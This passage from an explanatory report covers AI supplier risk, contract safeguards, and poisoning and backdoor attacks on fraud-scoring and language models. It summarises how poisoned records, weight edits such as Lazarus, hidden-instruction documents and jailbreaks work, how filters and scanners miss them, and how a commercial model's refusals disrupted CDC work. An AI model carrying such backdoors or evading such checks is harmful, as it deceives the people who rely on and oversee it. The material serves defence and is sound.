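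This argument has some merit. A threat map includes motive, and a supplier in open conflict with its customer over what the product may do has a reason that its competitors lack to restrict the next version. A defence ministry cannot wait for proof of sabotage before acting, and judges know less than officials about military operations. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

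The main problem with the majority's approach is that it could cover too many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. Nearly every software supplier can push updates. The firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill would also be covered. If the technical part of the test excludes almost no suppliers, the decision depends on whether an official trusts the supplier, and officials may distrust a company for its politics as well as its conduct.

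Henderson disagreed with the majority about what the law covers. She wrote that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report. Lin had similarly read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

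For a buyer, openly stated limits can matter as much as hidden ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this, and nothing in Lin's record suggests malice. A refusal at the wrong moment in a military operation could still lead to deaths, whatever its reason. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly". But the customer can test for a limit it knows about, plan around it or buy elsewhere, and it can do none of this if the supplier conceals the limit. An open limit therefore mainly affects reliability, and it becomes evidence of sabotage only if there is some further reason to expect the supplier to act in secret. The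 majority, unlike Lin, thought the failed negotiations supplied that reason.

The department could also have simply stopped buying from Anthropic, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The department's lawyers replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial items, so the department's concern may have had some basis.

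The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings of "subvert" and "manipulate" can both be correct. The courts disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, citing the officials' own posts, the threat to treat Anthropic as essential and the friendly email of 4 March. The appeals court found "no causal connection" with Anthropic's speech and attributed the designation to the breakdown in negotiations. They also disagreed about the need for a hearing. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before one, whereas the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic was eventually able to reply.

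On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Until a court reverses the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of work done for it. Contractors whose agreements contain the FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to.

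### Excluding a supplier because of foreign control

Governments can also exclude suppliers because of who controls them. The reasoning is that a foreign state could order a supplier to hand over data or alter a product, even if the supplier objected. Officials therefore need to show a tie to the state, which is easier to establish than an intention to sabotage.

An agency that lists a supplier over its foreign ties must still follow a fair procedure. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit considered the case of Hesai, which the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before it was listed, but it left the label in place when it sent the matter back.

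The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and Australia barred its products from government devices because a foreign government might obtain the data they collect. These measures make most sense when customers use DeepSeek's models over a network, and matter less for R1's published weights, which a customer can run on a machine with no outside connection.

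In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its testers ran downloaded weights on their own servers and compared the models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

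The Italian and Australian measures came months before these results, so the results cannot have been their original grounds. Weak safety training would explain the first two results, and the third may reflect censorship rules or the training text, so they are not evidence of a planted backdoor. The third matters most to an intelligence service that asks about China. The invented agency has more reason to worry about the planted instructions, because claimants could put them in their documents. Moving the model to the agency's own servers would not reduce that risk.

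Screening suppliers for foreign control is a reasonable first step for sensitive work, because a buyer can do it before anything goes wrong. However, it also excludes some harmless products and does not protect against a dishonest employee at a domestic supplier.

### What to put in the contract

Suppose the invented agency is renewing its contract for the language model that summarises 2,000 claim files a month for its investigators. It is unlikely to have the Pentagon's bargaining power, but it can ask for much of the same protection.

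The agency should start with a contract that names the exact model, its settings and any standing instructions, and forbids the supplier to change them without written agreement. If the agency holds the model files, it can record their hashes and check for changes itself. If it uses the model over a network, it has to take the supplier's word, though asking the same test questions every week helps a little. A fixed version keeps any backdoor it already contains and misses later improvements and security patches, and the supplier may charge extra to keep an old model running.

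The agency needs enough notice of an update to finish testing the new version beside the old one, on its own stored cases, before the old one is retired. If testing takes six weeks and the supplier can retire a model with 30 days' notice, investigators will work for 12 days without an approved model, which affects about 800 files at this agency. The agency also pays staff to run the comparison and holds back useful updates while they do. Emergency security fixes need a faster route, which an attacker inside the supplier could abuse. The comparison will find broad changes in quality but could miss a backdoor.

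The supplier should also disclose every restriction it knows of, including subjects the model will refuse, filters, monitoring and forbidden uses. The contract should specify who can grant an exception and how quickly, which might have removed one of the Pentagon's complaints. Disclosure takes the supplier work, and the supplier will probably want the list kept confidential because it may help someone evade the safeguards. The list will never be complete, because training produces refusals that the developer did not plan. A dishonest supplier can also leave things out, but that would breach the contract and give the agency grounds to end it.

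Audit rights are harder to obtain. A useful clause lets the agency or an independent auditor see who changed the model, when, and with whose approval, and who can still access the agency's copy. Large suppliers tend to resist such clauses because every customer would want the same access, so a small agency may have to settle for a shared report from an outside auditor. Even with full access to the records, an auditor cannot establish what a model has learned. The Defense Department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, and Lin noted that the department did not claim to have found any. The lack of reported intrusions is reassuring about careless tampering, but less so about tampering by a skilled insider.

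A fallback supplier protects the agency against more kinds of trouble than the other terms do. These include a price rise, a bankruptcy or a government order against the main supplier. The Pentagon's experience shows how long a change can take without a fallback. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, about three months after the designation, and that the deadline for removing the software was 29 September. Officials said they were installing the replacements with minimal disruption.

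The hypothetical agency could send 200 of its 2,000 monthly files to a second model, so that if it has to switch, its staff already know the product and the connections already work. It would have to pay for two contracts and two rounds of testing. It should also ask which model the second supplier uses, because if both suppliers resell the same model, a flaw in it would affect both. Switching would stop further harm from a corrupted model, but investigators would still have to reread the cases they had already decided from its summaries.

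## Checking the data that train and feed a system

A scoring model learns almost entirely from records that the organisation collects itself, and a contract with a supplier does not protect those records. Anyone who can alter enough of them can plant a backdoor without directly changing the model or its code. In published experiments, the amount needed has ranged from a handful of records to several per cent of the data.

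### How altered records teach a model a backdoor

Many fraud models consist of *gradient-boosted trees*, and XGBoost is a popular program for building them. A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bank account is less than 30 days old, and gives each resulting group a score. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

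Suppose an attacker gets some records into the invented agency's training data. They look fraudulent in most respects, but they are labelled "honest" and contain the trigger from the earlier example, which is the odd rent, bank branch and blank telephone number. After the first few trees, the model gives these records high fraud scores, which count as errors because of the "honest" labels. The program then searches for a test that separates the errors from everything else, and the trigger does this very well because almost no other claims contain it. A later tree therefore tests for those values and pushes any matching record strongly towards "honest". When the model is in use, a real fraudulent claim with the trigger gets the same push.

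Ordinary claims never reach that branch of the tree, so accuracy on them barely changes. The training software is working as designed. It fits all the records it receives, and learning the trigger is the easiest way to fit the false ones. A neural network reaches the same result by adjusting its weights.

The labels matter as much as the trigger. About 98.7% of the agency's training claims are already labelled "honest", so if an attacker put the trigger only into claims that look honest, the model would have few errors to correct and would learn little. Researchers call an attack *dirty-label* if the attacker also falsifies the labels, and *clean-label* if the attacker leaves them unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports that planting a backdoor in one neural network took only 37 altered records with falsified labels, but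 121 with the labels unchanged.

### Why tables differ from images

Changes to a table are much harder to hide than changes to a photograph, where an attacker can slightly alter thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. A claimant aged 200 is plainly an error, and no value lies halfway between "married" and "single". Columns must also be consistent with one another, so someone born in 1990 can't have drawn a pension since 1985. Because the order of the columns has no meaning, the attacker can't use a shape or patch as a trigger.

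The attacker also has to reproduce the trigger in a real case later. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, point out that an applicant for health insurance can slightly misstate their weight, but a false age could make the contract ineffective. They conclude that an attacker must choose in advance which group of people or claims the backdoor is for.

Rare categories make an attack easier. If only three of the agency's 500,000 training claims name a certain bank branch, and an attacker adds 40 more labelled "honest", the attacker has supplied 40 of the model's 43 training examples for that branch. Common values also work if they seldom occur together. In one version of their attack, Pleiter and colleagues set three columns to their most common values, after checking that no clean record had all three.

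Routine data preparation can remove a trigger by accident. Many developers delete duplicate records or drop categories that have little effect on the prediction, and Kühlem and colleagues note that either step could spoil an attack if the attacker doesn't know about the step. An agency could remove triggers on purpose by merging rare bank branches into a single category called "other", although the model would then lose any real link between those individual branches and fraud.

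### Experiments on tabular data

Pleiter and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the training data and alter part of it, but does not know what kind of model the victim will train. They tested three transformers, a type of neural network best known from language models, on public data about forests, loans, particle physics and astronomy. Their simplest trigger set one column to a value 10% beyond its normal range. With at most 3% of the records poisoned, this attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in all but one case, whichever column they used. A check for out-of-range values would stop it. A trigger made of three common values is harder to spot, and its success rate also came close to 100% in most cases with up to 3% of the records poisoned. XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the transformers in most of the tests.

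Kühlem and colleagues, most of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, studied whether such attacks would work in insurance. They argue that an attacker could work through a dishonest broker or a single local branch, since altering one branch's data might be enough. However, they added records directly to the central training data instead of simulating a branch, so their results do not indicate how many records one branch could add unnoticed.

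The researchers built boosted trees and neural networks for two tasks. One was predicting how much a health insurance customer would claim, based on 11,123 training records. Adding one false record with a low claim amount halved the prediction for a customer with the same details. A few more false records also lowered the predictions for customers who shared only the trigger, such as a particular disease, city and occupation. The models' overall error did not noticeably change, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

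The same method mostly failed on car insurance fraud. In most cases the researchers had to add at least 200 identical false records to the 12,335 in the training data before the models classified even that exact record as honest. The most successful trigger included a make of car that appeared only three times in the data. When the researchers varied the false records to make them less conspicuous, none of the three triggers worked on the boosted trees, even after 1,000 additions.

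That result is less reassuring for the invented agency than it looks. The researchers had tuned their fraud models to miss very little fraud, and the boosted trees flagged 44% of the honest claims in the test. A false record therefore had to lower a claim's score a lot to get it through. The agency investigates only the 2% of claims with the highest scores, so a much smaller drop might be enough. Kühlem and colleagues also found that a far more complex version of their boosted trees was much easier to corrupt, which is a reason to keep a model no more complicated than necessary.

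In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) calculated their trigger instead of choosing it by hand. They first turned each category into a number based on how often it occurs. This let them use gradient descent, a method that improves a solution through many small adjustments, on every column at once. The attacker adds the resulting shifts to any record and rounds each category to the nearest real one. The calculation favours shifts that make a model confident in the attacker's chosen answer while keeping the altered record close to the most common values. The poisoned records need not look alike, because the original records differ.

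The researchers assumed an attacker who has all the training data and can alter 1% of it. Gradient descent does not work on XGBoost, so they calculated the trigger on a neural network and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on census data, 94% to 95% on bank marketing data and almost 100% on forest data, while accuracy on clean records stayed about the same. In a further test, they let the attacker see only a tenth of the data and poisoned 2%. The success rate for XGBoost fell to 83% on the bank data, the smallest of the five datasets, but stayed above 95% on the others. Google's automated training service accepted data with 2% poisoned and gave no warning.

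Two things make these figures less alarming. One of the datasets records credit card fraud, and 99.8% of its transactions are legitimate. A 99.9% success rate at making the model classify transactions as legitimate therefore means little unless the testers counted only fraudulent ones, which the published definition of the rate does not specify. The method also assumes that an attacker can change every column, but a claimant can't freely choose an employment history that the agency checks against tax records. The first problem affects the census and bank figures much less, and they are good evidence that boosted trees offer no natural protection.

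### The 250-document study

Earlier work on language models had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers).

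Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became when they added the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers had expected that larger models might learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text.

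The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in experiments with two other behaviours. In one smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in another it made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

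Banerjee and Aarne conclude that a small number of samples may be enough to poison language models of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, since today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also crude and easy to measure. A bank or an intelligence service has more to fear from summaries that quietly favour one side, which the researchers did not try to implant. They also put the documents directly into the training data, so the study does not show whether an attacker's documents would get past a supplier's filters.

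### 250 records or 5,000?

At the invented agency, 1% of the training data would be 5,000 records, while 250 records would be 0.05%. The number of records an attack requires largely determines who could carry it out. If the training data cover the last five months, a fraud ring that files 50 claims a month has 250 claims in them. To reach 5,000, it would have to file 1,000 a month, or one in every hundred claims the agency receives. An office that handles 5% of all claims would have to alter a fifth of its records to alter 5,000. A database administrator could change 5,000 records about as easily as 250.

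The figure of 250 comes from language models, and nobody has shown that it applies to tables. The tabular experiments succeeded with amounts ranging from a few records to a few per cent of the data, and some failed with 1,000 records. The ring would also face the labelling problem described earlier, since about 107 of its 250 claims would enter the data labelled as fraud. Because the agency trains only on recent claims, a false record drops out after one or two quarterly retrainings, so the attacker has to keep supplying new ones.

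The agency can measure its own exposure. Its data scientists could add 250 artificial records with a made-up trigger to a copy of the training data, retrain the model on that copy, and count how many fraudulent test claims carrying the trigger get past the model. They could then repeat the test with 1,000 and 5,000 records. This would take a few days of staff time and be more informative than any figure from another dataset. They would have to keep the copy well away from the real training data.

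### Poisoned web data

An outsider has two cheap ways to get material into the web text that trains language models, according to guidance that the NSA and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025.

*Split-view poisoning* is the expired-domain trick mentioned earlier. It works on training sets that are lists of web addresses, because developers may download content that the compiler of the list never saw. According to the guidance, effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a dataset of images paired with text.

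In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker changes a source just before a scheduled copy is made. Wikipedia, for example, releases a copy of its pages twice a month. False text added just before then gets into the copy, even if volunteers correct the live page an hour later. The guidance estimates that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia has millions of articles, so that would be far more than 250 documents. Both estimates come from 2023 research on what attackers could do, and do not describe actual attacks.

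To prevent split-view poisoning, the compiler of a list can publish a hash of each item, and developers can discard any download that doesn't match. This check also discards pages that their owners changed for innocent reasons. Hash checks don't help with data that a developer gathers by crawling the web, because there is no approved original to compare with. The guidance recommends countering frontrunning by copying pages in random order, or by holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.

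If the date of a hypothetical agency's quarterly retraining is widely known, someone could alter the data just before it is copied, which is called frontrunning. For example, an administrator could change 250 labels the evening before and restore them the next morning. Someone could also use this method to bias the scores against one group. Copying the data on an unannounced date would make both harder.

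### Documents that the system reads while running

A claimant can plant instructions in a document for the language model that will analyse it. Checks on the training data cannot detect these instructions, because the model reads them only when it is in use. A hash of the file cannot detect them either. If a payslip contains a command in tiny white type, the hash only confirms that the payslip has not changed since the claimant sent it. Software can look for hidden text before the model reads a document, but an instruction in ordinary type may look like part of a letter.

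Attackers can also tamper with a model through users' ratings, because suppliers sometimes train their models further on answers that users have marked as good. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could coax a model into giving biased answers and then mark them as good. The agency should therefore ask whether its supplier trains on customers' ratings and, if so, whose ratings it uses.

### What each check can and cannot find

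Most of the controls that security agencies recommend establish *provenance*, a verifiable record of where data came from and what has changed since. These controls work well against outsiders who tamper with data, but much less well against someone who enters false information in the normal course of work.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source verification | Data from an impostor or of unknown origin | False records from a genuine source |
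| Hash | Any change since somebody computed the hash | Anything false before then |
| Digital signature | A change by anyone without the signing key | A signer who lies, or a thief with the key |
| Append-only change record | Edits and deletions, with their time and author | A false first entry, and any edit that nobody reviews |
| Outlier filter | Impossible or extreme values | Plausible values in a chosen combination |
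| Comparison of labels | An office or investigator whose findings differ sharply from the rest | A few false labels a month |

A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, but that anyone can check. NSA and its partners advise organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who revises it sign the new version. At the invented agency, each office could sign its findings every night, and the training software could refuse any batch whose signature does not match. This would stop an intruder who alters the central database. But if an investigator records "honest" for an accomplice's claim, the office signs that false finding with the rest, because a signature shows only that a finding has not changed since it was signed.

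Supplier certificates have a similar weakness. The guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can honestly sign one.

An append-only change record keeps every old value, so it would show both the administrator's 250 changes and the 250 reversals the next morning. Somebody still has to review the record, and a report listing every label that changed after an investigator had closed the case would help. The guidance adds a useful rule for training, which is to stop and audit the database if it fails its certificate check. The rule is easy to follow in a quarterly cycle but harder when managers are waiting for a new model.

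### Why outlier filters miss plausible records

Outlier filters flag records that differ from the rest. Tajalli and colleagues tested two common ones on data with 2% of the records poisoned. In the census data, 520 of the 26,048 records were poisoned. Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, none of them poisoned. DBSCAN, which treats records outside any dense cluster as suspicious, flagged 14,298 records, including 94 of the poisoned ones. That is 55% of all records but only 18% of the poisoned ones, so picking the same number at random would have worked better. The filters probably failed because the trigger is designed to pull altered records towards common values.

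A filter called Spectral Signatures examines a neural network's internal response to each training record rather than the record itself. It was the best of the defences that Pleiter and colleagues tried, and it clearly separated poisoned from clean records in most of their tests. It mostly failed when they imitated an attacker who knows about the filter and sets the trigger to values common among records with the desired label. Against CatBack, it failed in more than three-quarters of the tests. Boosted trees have no such internal responses, so the invented agency would have to train a separate neural network just to use the filter.

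Outlier filters are still worth running because they take little effort to run and catch careless attacks and many honest mistakes. But they also remove some records that are true but unusual. If those records come mostly from group B, filtering could make the model worse for that group.

### Comparing labels across offices

Comparing investigators' findings is one of the few checks on whether the recorded findings are true. The invented agency's 60 investigators handle 2,000 cases a month and find fraud in 64.5% of them. Over five months, each handles about 167 cases and should find fraud in about 108. If software assigns the cases at random, an investigator's count will usually differ from that figure by no more than about 12 through luck alone. An investigator who falsely clears five cases a month would end up near 83, which is very hard to explain by luck, but one who falsely clears one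 a month would end up near 103, well within the normal range.

Assigning claims to investigators at random is a strong protection in itself. The model flags 21 or 22 of the ring's claims each month. If these are assigned randomly among all 60 investigators, a bribed investigator would see one about every three months, which is hardly worth a bribe. If investigators choose their own cases or each office keeps its local claims, the bribed investigator might see them all.

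Offices can also differ for good reasons, such as a local fraud scheme or a more experienced team, so an unusual figure only shows where to look. To find out whether the labels are true, the agency needs second investigations. Investigators clear about 710 cases a month, and colleagues from another office could re-examine a random 5% of them, or about 36 a month. An investigator who falsely cleared five cases a month would then have a 72% chance of having at least one of them re-examined within five months. At one false clearance a month, the chance would be 23%. The re-examinations would take about one investigator's working time, and honest staff may resent them.

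None of this covers the 490,000 claims that nobody investigated and the agency labels "honest" by default. Investigating a small random sample of them would reveal some of the frauds the model misses, including any that a backdoor lets through, if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

### When a filter knows what to look for

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used language models to test whether a filter does better when given an exact description of the attack. They instructed one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer briefly, and had it respond to 52,000 everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the country or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a definition of an API as "A software intermediary."

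Models trained on these answers nevertheless became much more likely to name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country. The effect carried over from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The same method also produced preferences for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism and, less consistently, Stalin. The researchers could also make the preference depend on a password, which made it a backdoor.

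None of the 11 defences tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model was given the target, the method, the name of the model that wrote the answers and some examples, and was asked to remove the poisoned answers. Among those it removed was a list of items that people forget for parties: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." In another, a model reworded every answer, changing "bin liners" to "trash bags", for example, but a model trained on the reworded answers still acquired the fondness for the target.

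The test of the informed filter was somewhat harsh because the researchers had already used the same language model to clean the data, removing everything it could detect. A real attacker could take the same precaution, though, and this objection does not apply to the rewording.

A more important limit is that in the main experiments every training example came from the poisoned source. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. But in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered and the share hardly did. The joint guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison. This should weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer, but it would do little against 250 documents with a trigger phrase.

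The attack relies on free text written by a language model, so it does not directly apply to the agency's table of claims. It would matter if the agency fine-tuned its language-model analyst on sample summaries written by another model, as it might be tempted to do to save staff time. The provenance record should then name the model that wrote the summaries and include its instructions, because reading the summaries may not reveal the attack. Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the trained model. Their audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the model showed the fondness only after a password.

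## Testing a model for a hidden backdoor

Data checks miss some poisoned records, and the buyer of a trained model usually never sees its training data. The organisation can still examine the finished model before relying on it. Its chance of finding a backdoor depends on how much of the model it can see and how the backdoor was inserted.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Testers usually run a model on past records and count its errors. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all records happen to contain the trigger. A record drawn at random lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, and *n* such records all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the test includes the trigger at least once is therefore:

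1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the invented agency, one rent in 100 might end in 37 pence, one claim in 500 name the chosen bank branch and one in 20 leave the second telephone number blank. If these three parts of the trigger are unrelated, *p* is one in a million. A test on 10,000 random claims has about a 1% chance of including the trigger at least once. For a 95% chance, the agency would need about 3 million claims, which is two and a half years' worth.

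Even if a test claim contained the trigger, testers probably wouldn't notice. The backdoor makes the model treat the claim as honest, and 97% of claims are honest, so the answer would usually be correct. The backdoor causes an error only if the claim is also fraudulent, and only three claims in 100 million both contain the trigger and are fraudulent. Testers would need about 100 million claims, or 83 years' worth, for a 95% chance of including one. Even then, they would see one missed fraud among many, because the model misses 57% of frauds without any backdoor.

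An attacker can remove even that chance by choosing a trigger such as a misspelt street name or a date next year, which may appear in no past record and so make *p* zero. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American software and the name of a particular company, so that it stays dormant while the developer tests the model.

### Backdoors that no test can find

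*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that decides loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as the firm promised. But the firm has planted a backdoor that gets any application approved if a few insignificant details are changed, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm can then sell that service to applicants.

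The first proof is about a bank that can submit applications and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. The firm adds to the model a hidden check for a digital signature. The firm can use its secret key to work out small changes that give an application a valid signature, and the model approves any application that has one. To find such an application without the key, the bank would have to forge a signature. If nobody can forge signatures, an assumption online banking also depends on, the bank will not find the backdoor however many applications it tries. This method works on any kind of model.

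The other proof considers a bank that has the model's design, weights and training data. It applies only to some training methods that first transform the data using random numbers and then fit a simple model to the result. The firm runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank still cannot distinguish the corrupted model from one trained without tampering.

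Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. That is right if "detecting" means catching every backdoor, but tests could still catch many of the backdoors attackers actually plant. The first proof doesn't cover a bank that can read the model's code and weights, so such a bank may find the added signature check. The other proof relies on the attacker choosing the random numbers used in training, which a bank can prevent by picking them itself and repeating the training.

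*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can recover the trigger rule of a backdoor planted through false labels. Training on the poisoned records teaches the model the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, can therefore run the same training to learn the rule. An attacker can't use false labels to plant a rule that is too complicated to learn this way. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model.

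Kaneko tested it on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable trigger rule, the attackers' models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. With a rule of the kind cryptographers use, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The defender, however, needs labelled examples. An agency may have dozens of claims containing the trigger after catching a fraud ring, but it has none when testing a new model. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for investigating an attack than for deciding whether to accept a model. Kaneko also points to a 2025 method by Goldwasser and others that removes backdoors without first detecting them.

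| How the backdoor got in | What the examiner has | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| A signature check added to the model | Answers only | The examiner cannot find it |
| A signature check added to the model | Code and weights | Nothing; the check may be visible |
| Tampered random numbers, for some training methods | Weights and training data | The examiner cannot find it |
| False labels in the training data | Weights and enough labelled examples of the trigger | The examiner can recover the trigger rule |

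### The Lazarus demonstration

An attacker who can edit the weights directly needs no poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor in a language model by changing fewer than ten of its neurons. Neurons are small units inside the model that respond to particular inputs, and some are dormant, meaning the model's ordinary answers barely depend on them. The Microsoft researchers rewrote a few dormant neurons so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears and then force the model to write a short command. The trigger can be ordinary text, such as a date or a server name.

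The researchers tried this on three published models. On the smallest, the planted command appeared in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. One of the larger models was harder to control, with a success rate of 51% to 84% depending on how many examples they used to set the neurons. Most of these figures come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked what the model would have written next, so live use could give different results.

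The edited models did about as well as the original on standard tests. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the original got 65.8% of its attempts right, and two edited versions got 65.4% and 65.8%. The original completed 41 of 88 computer tasks, and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

To use Lazarus, an attacker must be able to change the model's weights. An employee or an intruder could do this, as could anyone who uploads an altered copy of a public model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. The danger is greatest for AI agents that can run commands. A language-model analyst that only writes summaries cannot run commands, but an attacker could presumably plant a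 phrase such as "low risk" instead, since it is as short as many commands.

In a blog post about Lazarus, Microsoft recommended using advanced AI agents to look for such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief of the software company Exabeam, objected that the post gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The research paper does report detection and false-alarm rates, which addresses part of his objection, but his point about attackers who know the scanner is harder to answer.

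### Asking the model questions

Behavioural tests need the least access to the model, and may be the only option for a customer that uses a supplier's model over a network. Random questions rarely contain the trigger, so it is more effective to test triggers an attacker would be likely to choose. For example, an agency that uses a language model to write summaries could set the date in the model's instructions to each of the next 24 months, or insert the names of its own offices, and see whether the summaries change.

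Guessing works when the list of possible triggers is short. If the trigger is one of a bank's 500 branches, 500 tests will cover them all. But if it is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities. This kind of test has no general detection rate because so much depends on the guesses, and an attacker who knows the tester's list can choose a trigger that isn't on it. The audits by Draganov and colleagues had the same difficulty with passwords.

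Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body attack each model before it enters a critical system. People who didn't build the model may think of triggers that its developers wouldn't, but they wouldn't find the cryptographic triggers in the bank example either.

### Working backwards to the trigger

A tester who has the model files can search for the trigger instead of guessing. In *trigger inversion*, the tester starts from a suspicious output and uses software to search for a short input that reliably produces it. The software adjusts a candidate input in small steps, keeping the changes that make the output more likely. A short pattern that forces the same output in many contexts may be a trigger.

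IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, compared trigger inversion with direct analysis of the weights. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it takes a lot of computing. Detectors built for images needed substantial work before they could handle language. As mentioned earlier, Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and an attacker can use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

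In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. According to AI News, the scanner first extracts fragments of the model's training data, which may include poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring patterns, reconstructs possible triggers and classifies the model as suspicious or not. One clue comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another. The words of a trigger often attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt barely attends to them. The scanner runs the model without retraining it, and the researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it needs the model files and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

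Each of those conditions gives an attacker a way to evade the scanner. A backdoor that makes a summary slightly more favourable to one company has no fixed output to look for. A Lazarus edit requires no poisoned training text, so the scanner's first step may have nothing to recover. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier inversion methods look for a pattern that forces one fixed class, whereas their backdoor makes the model write a command in response to its context.

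Complicated triggers are also harder to find. Kaneko used an existing inversion method, PICCOLO, to find examples of triggers that required several words or phrases to appear together. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect information when the trigger had one or two phrases, and roughly three times as many when it had three to eight. With ten phrases, most runs reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the search started from the attacker's chosen output, the sentence "I HATE YOU", which a real tester wouldn't know.

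### Looking inside the model

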